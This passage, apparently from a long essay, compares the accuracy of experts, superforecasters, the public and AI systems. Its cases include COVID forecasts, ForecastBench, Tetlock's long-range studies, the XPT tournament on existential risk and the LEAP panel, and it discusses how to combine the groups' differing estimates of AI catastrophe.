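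The British fatality rate is the exception, because the experts guessed a little too low and the laypeople much too high. Giving the laypeople up to about 15% of the weight would have brought the forecast closer to the outcome. Equal weights would have given about 25 deaths per 1,000 infections, with more than five times the experts' error. In April 2020, nobody could have known which of the four questions would be the exception.

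Numeracy helped laypeople, but those in the top quarter on a numeracy test were still less accurate than the experts, with median forecasts of 25,000 deaths and 800,000 infections. Recchia and colleagues also asked everyone for a range that had a 75% chance of containing the answer, and averaged these ranges into one distribution for each group. The experts' distribution scored better than the numerate laypeople's on all four questions.

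Both groups were overconfident. The experts' 75% ranges contained the outcome 36% to 57% of the time, depending on the question, compared with 8% to 20% for laypeople. An official who had asked only the experts would have planned for fewer than half the deaths that occurred, and asking the public would have made the plan worse.

Four questions about one disease are a small sample, and three of the "outcomes" are estimates from epidemiological models. Still, few other studies have asked ordinary survey respondents and experts the same questions and later checked their answers against outcomes. Like people forecasting a pandemic in its early weeks, people forecasting AI timelines have to judge something that may grow exponentially.

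*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared people with statistical models at short-term epidemic forecasting, one on influenza-like illness and two on COVID-19. People tended to beat the models at predicting cases. In the COVID-19 studies, pooled model forecasts beat pooled human forecasts at predicting deaths, even when the human pool included only self-declared experts.

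### AI systems as competitors

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how well general-purpose AI systems forecast. An automated process collects questions from forecasting sites, prediction markets and public datasets. All the questions are about future events, so no AI system can have seen the answers in training. In 2024, members of the public and superforecasters answered the same 200 questions, and the researchers took each group's median forecast.

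In ForecastBench, the superforecasters' median was clearly more accurate than the best of 17 AI models, and the top models were only about as accurate as the public's median. Karger and colleagues call the superforecasters "expert forecasters", but ForecastBench has no score for domain experts.

The models soon overtook the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published an update called *How well can large language models predict the future*, and a reader observed that nearly every leading model with access to tools was already ahead of the public's median.

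By July 2026 the best AI systems had about caught up with the superforecasters too, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. The data don't show a clear difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but a modest difference in either direction is still possible.

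In May, AI systems matched superforecasters on questions drawn from datasets, such as whether a share price or a count of protests would rise. These questions suit systems that can look up a lot of data. Cassi's system has since also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting sites and markets, which are more often about one-off events.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes what this means. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, though they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty to compare the two. It agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

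Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy human forecasts. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. The company cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market on the same kind of decision. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% for a time.

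Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters surveyed by the institute also objected that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat a fixed score by luck. The fixed score also rests on few market questions, the more demanding kind. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark's market scores, counts 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters and 521 dataset questions. Each set makes up half of the overall score, so one market question counts as much as about nine dataset questions.

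Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI, but results from Metaculus give its doubts some support. Metaculus scores AI systems against both its users and a panel of professional forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, as of May 2026, standard commercial models were approaching the accuracy of the users' pooled forecast but were still far behind the professionals. Systems built specially for forecasting were about nine months ahead of the standard models.

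The best human teams may still have an edge over AI, but an official can get an AI forecast in minutes for very little money, and at short horizons it will probably be better than the median of a public survey. To be useful, a human crowd therefore has to improve on the experts and the AI forecast combined. A prediction market adds little to the forecast of an AI system that has already read the market price. However, a system that relies on human forecasts would lose some accuracy if people stopped making them.

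All of these results are for short horizons. Each dataset question in ForecastBench has eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years, but most resolved questions are at the shortest ones, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out. The superforecasters' one-year forecasts from July 2024 could be scored in July 2025, but their three-year forecasts can't be scored until July 2027. Forecasts by the newest AI systems have had at most months to resolve. Nobody has yet scored today's AI systems against people on a ten-year forecast.

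### Why long records are scarce

Few long-range forecasts are useful for measuring accuracy. Luke Muehlhauser looked for usable ones in Open Philanthropy's 2019 review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. One forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Another, from 1975, was that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000.

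The population forecast is easy to check and was fairly close to the true figure of about 6.1 billion. But it came without a probability or a range, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Others are precise but depend on information that is secret, unreliable or missing. Open Philanthropy notes that this problem is especially common at long range, because a government may stop collecting the relevant statistic before the forecast comes due.

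The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided these problems by asking for probabilities on precisely worded questions. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts that specialists began making in the 1980s about political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Readers often take it to show that experts do no better than amateurs or chimpanzees throwing darts.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later rejected that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The experts beat chance, but they struggled to beat people from other fields and often did no better than someone who assumed that things would keep happening at their past rate. Specialists and non-specialists alike were less accurate the further ahead they forecast.

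Gavin Leech, checking the book for Arb, found that the people Tetlock called "dilettantes" were experts with doctorates answering questions outside their own fields. The undergraduates in the study did far worse. So the book suggests that an economist may forecast Russian politics about as well as a Russia specialist, but it gives no reason to think that a random member of the public could.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

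Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997 they estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

The samples were tiny. In 1988 there were 13 forecasters, four of whom counted as experts on nuclear proliferation. In 1997 there were 34, of whom 11 counted as experts on proliferation and nine as experts on borders. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, and someone could be an expert on one topic and a non-expert on the other. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points.

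The table gives individuals' average Brier scores on the modern 0-to-1 scale. The last column gives the score someone would get by forecasting the true average rate of change for every case, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | True average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
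| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than non-experts. Over 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test weapons and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea held its first test in 2006.

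The experts' advantage on nuclear proliferation grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how reliably each group ranked countries that acquired nuclear weapons above those that didn't, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. As the forecast range increased from 5 to 25 years, the experts' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. For border changes, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

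Adding the non-experts' forecasts to the experts' would have made them less accurate on nuclear weapons. The same paper lists each group's average 25-year forecast for 11 countries. The experts' averages have a Brier score of 0.059 and the non-experts' 0.108. An equal mixture scores 0.080, which is worse than the experts alone, and a mixture with any smaller share for the non-experts would also be worse. In nine of the 11 countries, the non-experts erred in the same direction as the experts and by more. They were slightly closer to the truth only on Germany and Iran.

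The results for forecasts about borders are more encouraging for non-experts. A pool of non-experts was slightly more accurate than a pool of experts, though it was also larger. Since neither group had a clear advantage, combining them would probably have done no harm and might have helped a little.

For both topics and at every horizon, the average forecast of a large enough group beat the typical individual in it, and the gain was largest at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method that tries to combine what different forecasters know. It did best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better at 25. They suggest that disagreement about the distant future may be mostly noise, which averaging removes.

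Most of these forecasters made the same mistake, so averaging could not remove it. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. People who gave 10% or more for the first five years usually raised their forecasts for later dates by less than this calculation requires. Nuclear experts' forecasts came closest to the calculation. The same mistake would make people's forecasts of AI risk by 2100 too low compared with their forecasts for 2030.

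The evidence for the expert advantage is slim. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and the same countries recur across three horizons and two surveys. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose easy questions in a calm period of history. They also fitted a curve to the results and projected it forward, comparing the forecasts with always saying 50%, which is a very easy baseline to beat for events this rare. On that projection, nuclear experts would still beat the baseline after a century, while border forecasts would be no better than it after about 50 years.

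In a commentary on the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the results differed by topic because expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs fairly specific technical means and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people specialize in all of Quebec, Kurdistan and Eritrea.

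### Questions with no base rate

Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because they wanted change to be rare but not too rare, occurring in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. Forecasters could look at earlier cases of proliferation and secession to see how often they happen and what comes before them, but AI catastrophe has no earlier cases.

The 1997 survey contained one question of this sort, about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. No one had done so since 1945. Proliferation experts gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, and non-experts gave 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in either period, so the experts scored better. But this is a single outcome, and an uninformed guess of 0% would have scored better than both groups.

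If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with average Brier scores of 0.85 for the experts and 0.73 for the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes, since it penalizes people much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. But that score would not have shown who was right in 1997, because both groups forecast peace as the most likely result.

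The two groups' forecasts also converged at longer horizons. The experts gave 29% and the non-experts 30% over 50 years, and 40% and 42% over 100 years. Because the 100-year forecasts were so close, knowing in 1997 that the experts would do better on proliferation would not have helped anyone improve them. The agreement could reflect good judgment, or the same guess about something neither group knew how to estimate.

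Knowing which group forecast better on these other questions doesn't settle how much weight an official should give non-experts on AI catastrophe. If an AI disaster would have regular causes that AI researchers have learned to recognise, forecasting it resembles forecasting nuclear proliferation, and adding generalists could make the forecast worse. If it would depend on a complex mix of politics, business and accident, forecasting it is more like forecasting a border change, and a pool of well-informed generalists may do as well as the specialists. Deciding which case applies is itself a judgment about AI, and experts and generalists may disagree about it for the same reasons that they disagree about the risk.

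## Tournaments in which generalists and experts debated AI risk

In 2021, Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger applied for a grant to test whether generalists and specialists would converge in their forecasts of threats to humanity after debating them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of such threats. Karger told 80,000 Hours that many people cited Ord's table even though it held one person's forecasts, and that he had found no systematic survey to compare it with. The resulting tournament, the XPT, ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

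### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses these figures, but the tournament's full report counts 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others in biological, nuclear or climate risks or in long-run risks generally. Karger's team wrote to university labs, companies and think tanks and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who was an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, so the experts' median forecast may not match that of AI researchers in general.

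Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also explained their forecasts in writing, and wrote more than 5 million words in total.

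Every participant had to forecast the main risks to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much it would cost to train the largest AI system. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered anything from public annoyance to human extinction.

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A cash reward for accuracy would have been pointless for 2100 forecasts, so they paid participants for predicting what others would say and separately asked for their own opinions, unpaid. Most of the published medians come from the unpaid opinions. To encourage persuasion, the organisers had teammates vote for the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners.

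Catastrophe again meant a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains.

### Where the two groups disagreed

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for a single risk, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
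| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but the experts' estimate of the risk from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Later in the same interview, Karger gives the AI estimates as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, which match the groups' medians for extinction from any cause.

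The bottom row shows that the groups agreed on the risk from asteroids, which people can estimate from millions of years of data. That agreement counts against one simple explanation, that specialists exaggerate every danger or handle small probabilities badly. Astral Codex Ten found the same pattern elsewhere in the results: the groups gave similar answers where the past was a clear guide and disagreed about things that had never happened.

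AI experts and superforecasters also differed less about AI's abilities than about its effects. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively. But experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters saw only a 2% to 3% chance.

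That tenfold gap is about as large as the gap on extinction, so the two may have the same cause. Suppose AI could wipe people out only in a world where it had become powerful enough to cause such growth. The experts' figures would then imply a 12% chance of extinction in that world (3 divided by 25), and the superforecasters' about 15% (0.38 divided by 2.5). This arithmetic is rough, since the medians may come from different people, and the assumption could easily be wrong. If the result is roughly right, the groups largely agreed on how dangerous AI would be if it transformed the world, and disagreed mainly about whether it will do so this century.

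Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, guessed that about half the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become by 2100. The organisers found that superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to stall. When they asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, the median chance of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure without that assumption. So superforecasters seem to have expected AGI to arrive but to change the world less than the experts thought it would.

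### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs". Between the private forecasts and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

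Only the experts moved toward the other group. The superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' starting position. Karger does not put much weight on the change. It is statistically significant by a conventional test, but that test assumes independent forecasts, and the participants had spent months talking to one another. The experts might also have been reacting to news about AI safety.

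Karger followed the discussions as they happened. In some, an expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence at all, and neither would change their mind. In others, someone pointed out a fact that the other person had forgotten, and the forecast changed. Karger thought some conversations were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

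Some participants were harsher. One, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, wrote that only about a third of their team joined in and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. The commenter had apparently been classed as a superforecaster but thought the label undeserved. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions instead of devoting most of it to a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

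Karger replies that critics can always say participants should have tried harder, and that earlier studies of these risks got less engagement from their experts. But he accepts much of the criticism. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure, perhaps by having people who disagree talk on a call.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for why forecasts did not move closer over four months of discussion. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views instead of weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, especially on questions so distant that they would never learn the answer. In support, the paper reports that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only at long range and overestimated how worried other people were.

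The second finding suggests that the worried participants misjudged the people around them, but the first is weaker evidence of bias. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, because, as Karger himself has pointed out, an exponential curve looks almost flat at first. Confirmation bias would also make sceptics equally unlikely to change their minds.

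### Who signed up, and who stayed

Experts who join a four-month tournament on existential risk are probably not typical of their fields. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that people either enter the study of existential risk because they expect a catastrophe or come to need the prospect of one to justify their jobs. If that is the main reason for the gap between the two groups' forecasts, the experts' 3% reflects the view of a worried subset, and a random sample of AI researchers would probably give a lower figure.

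Karger grants that the recruitment was ad hoc but sees selection working in the other direction too. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy with work on preventing disasters to spend 50 hours on forecasts. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If many people stayed out for these reasons, the tournament drew the less worried experts and the more worried superforecasters, and the real gap between the two populations is larger than eightfold. He also notes that the experts' figures are close to those in earlier expert surveys, though worried people may have been keener to answer those as well.

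Dropout was another problem, with about 51% of the experts leaving before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If AI experts left at that rate, only about 16 of the 32 remained, and losing two or three people from a group that small can shift its median considerably. Karger agrees that dropout makes it hard to measure how much people changed their minds. He is less worried about the final medians, because participants had already given independent forecasts and those who stayed did not change theirs much.

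### How much the superforecasters knew about AI

McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could see why someone who followed AI through the headlines would think so, after 75 years in which AI always seemed about 30 years away. He could not get them to look closely enough at the technology to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand causality. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

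He also thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A participant from the opposite camp wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with serious criticism of their arguments. Each saw only part of the tournament, but if they are right, the XPT was less a test of expert knowledge against forecasting skill than its design suggests.

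If the superforecasters had merely been out of touch with AI in 2022, they should have become more worried after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, and most kept their estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and GPT-4 had been out for only two months.

### A second attempt with 22 people

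The Forecasting Research Institute also gave people more time on AI alone. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and had them work together for eight weeks to try to find out why they disagreed. The institute calls this an adversarial collaboration. Lohn's example of a 25% forecast and a 0.1% forecast comes from this project.

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had given very low estimates in the XPT. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them as thoughtful advocates. This was partly a response to the complaint that the XPT's experts had represented their side poorly. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and questioned outside experts. The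 median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, a category that covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said that the project's arguments were not the reason.

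Misunderstanding does not explain the groups' continued disagreement very well, because each could summarise the other's arguments accurately by the end. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have resolved it when 80 did not. The result also weakens the idea that superforecasters were unworried only because they had not studied the subject. It does not refute that idea, because the organisers had picked these nine for their low estimates, and a typical superforecaster might have changed their estimate more.

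The participants then looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. These numbers imply that their estimate would fall only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen, which they thought was 99% likely.

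Resolving even a top crux would be expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Several events pointing the same way might narrow it further, but the organisers could not ask about every combination of 30 questions. People may also mispredict how they will react to news. Still, neither side expected to settle the disagreement by the end of the decade.

The two groups disagreed partly about timing. Both thought that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics said 2450. Some sceptics thought that an AI would need physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do great harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

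The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction and a collapse in population or human well-being. If the risk were the same every year, the sceptics' 30% would imply about a 2.7% chance before 2100, more than 20 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe by that date. The two forecasts cover different outcomes, so they may be consistent, but the sceptics must have expected either that most of the danger lies after 2100 or that most of it falls short of existential catastrophe. An official who took 0.12% to mean "AI is safe" would have misread the sceptics, many of whom thought their own estimates worryingly high.

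The disagreement about dates reflected different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

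Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suggested that the concerned group may have favoured long arguments only because of the position it had to defend, since predicting a break with the past requires a theory, whereas a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever has to make them, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record should count heavily against an argument. But those people had been recruited as sceptics, so their failure to be persuaded is much weaker evidence than it first appears.

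### Combining 3% with 0.38%

Suppose the official wants to turn the XPT's two medians for AI extinction into one number. The right method depends on why they differ.

If the groups started from the same assumption and then learned different things, the official should combine what they learned. Working in odds, this means multiplying the two groups' odds and dividing by the odds they started from, since each group has already counted those once. The answer depends heavily on the starting point:

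| Shared starting probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

If both groups started at 0.1%, they have found separate reasons to worry more, and someone who knew all of those reasons should worry more than either group. If they started at 5%, both have found reasons to worry less. Karger warns that people who see two forecasts tend to assume the truth lies between them, and the table shows one way this assumption could be wrong.

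But the groups may have seen the same evidence and started from different assumptions, in which case there is no separate evidence to combine. The eightfold gap would have existed before anyone looked at the evidence, and the 1.7% average would be a compromise between two assumptions about how often the world changes abruptly.

The tournaments mostly support this second account. By the end, participants had read one another's arguments, and those in the smaller project could restate them. They agreed about asteroids and largely agreed about AI's abilities. People who feared AI also tended to fear pandemics and nuclear war, as one would expect if their forecasts partly reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is. Karger points out that the risks may really be connected, since AI could make biological weapons easier to build. He thinks the data can't separate the two explanations.

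Some evidence stayed private because the tournament banned sharing hazardous information. A biology expert wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this ban had made it harder to persuade superforecasters about engineered pathogens. On AI, the same person had little to contribute and "just went with what everyone else was predicting". Such forecasts increase the number of participants without adding information. In the smaller project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so members of a group probably share many of their errors. If the correlation between those errors were 0.5, forecasts from 11 people would together be less informative than forecasts from two independent people.

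Some starting assumptions can still deserve more weight than others. Superforecasters tend to expect slow change, which has served them well on questions about the next year. That habit may be a sound lesson from many fields or a poor guide to an unusual technology. Results so far don't show which, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

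After considering the results, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still several times the experts' median. He had been tempted to go lower until he read McCluskey's account of the arguments participants made.

Karger advises trying both numbers to see whether the decision changes. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, and found that the answer depended greatly on which group's forecasts he used. The official could easily face the same problem. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and the official thinks it worth adopting if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points of risk. The rule would remove 0.3 points according to the experts' forecast, which is enough, but only about 0.04 according to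 the superforecasters', which is not. The average of the two forecasts gives 0.17, so an official who saw only the average would approve the rule without knowing that the decision depended on which group to believe.

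## Scored forecasts of AI progress

The XPT's participants never agreed about 2100, but their forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 offer some evidence about which group understood AI better in 2022. Those questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

### What the XPT's participants expected of AI

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

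The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

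Experts and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Any weighted average of the two groups' forecasts would therefore have given the outcomes a lower probability than the experts did. With equal weights, the average probability across the four questions would have been about 17%, compared with 24.6% for the experts alone.

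The four outcomes favour the experts' view of AI, but they are not independent evidence, because language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all these scores together. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each question and multiplying the results gives about 65, so the outcomes would favour the experts' view by 65 to 1 if they were independent. If they were really one surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

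Superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Adding the superforecasters' view would have improved both of the experts' forecasts.

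In both fields, superforecasters expected less technological progress than the specialists did, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about hydrogen. They may have been cautious about new technology in general rather than mistaken about AI in particular. If so, their record on AI benchmarks mainly shows that this general caution led them to underestimate AI progress.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not statistically significant, at 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would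 put them at about the 3rd percentile.

Pooling made the forecasts much more accurate, with the median of the participants' forecasts about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But this compares a crowd with its own members, so it doesn't show that the superforecasters improved on the experts' pooled forecast.

The median forecast also did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the evidence that it beat a forecast of no change was weak. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, an official could extend the trend in a few minutes, while the median forecast took 169 people months of work.

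### A panel that includes the public

The institute's newer project, LEAP, has put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Their forecasts differed little by field. The institute found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of comparisons between pairs of these groups, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

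The institute recruited the public by inviting about 2,600 people who had taken part in its earlier studies through an online survey platform. It favoured people who had been highly engaged in projects lasting several weeks. Too few Republicans over 50 and people whose education had ended with high school joined, so it recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers to match the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and party.

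Weighting can't correct for the selection of diligent people into LEAP's public sample. The median public respondent spent 29 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as a major American opinion poll usually takes. Respondents could also win prizes for accuracy. They are probably better forecasters than people picked at random, so if adding their forecasts makes an aggregate forecast worse, adding those of a random sample probably would too.

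The experts were also self-selected, and 28% of those who took part had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving the participants with these ties less weight did not meaningfully change the results, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that expert forecasts of AI progress reflect the worries of one subculture.

LEAP's first three rounds produced 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. Superforecasters were much closer to the experts, with no significant difference in 69% of cases. They expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Members of the public who had been accurate in other studies did not consistently expect more or less progress than those who had been inaccurate.

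The institute corrected its account of one widely quoted result. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert might give that answer if they saw a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel would choose it, but they would also give it if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and most would not.

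The institute reworded its report and announcement after a blogger known as titotal explained the mistake, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, with no slower option. The institute's researchers replied that people could still choose "slow" as the closest match.

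The public's average answer for rapid progress was 26%, slightly higher than the experts'. This may only reflect how the public expected the panel to vote, rather than an exception to the public's usual caution.

### How the groups' expectations have changed

LEAP has asked twice how much AI will matter by 2040. On its scale, credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity is a "technology of the century" (level 8) and agriculture is a "technology of the millennium" (level 9). In summer 2025, experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8, and the public gave it 43%.

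The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. Its June report compares the average level expected in each round by people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

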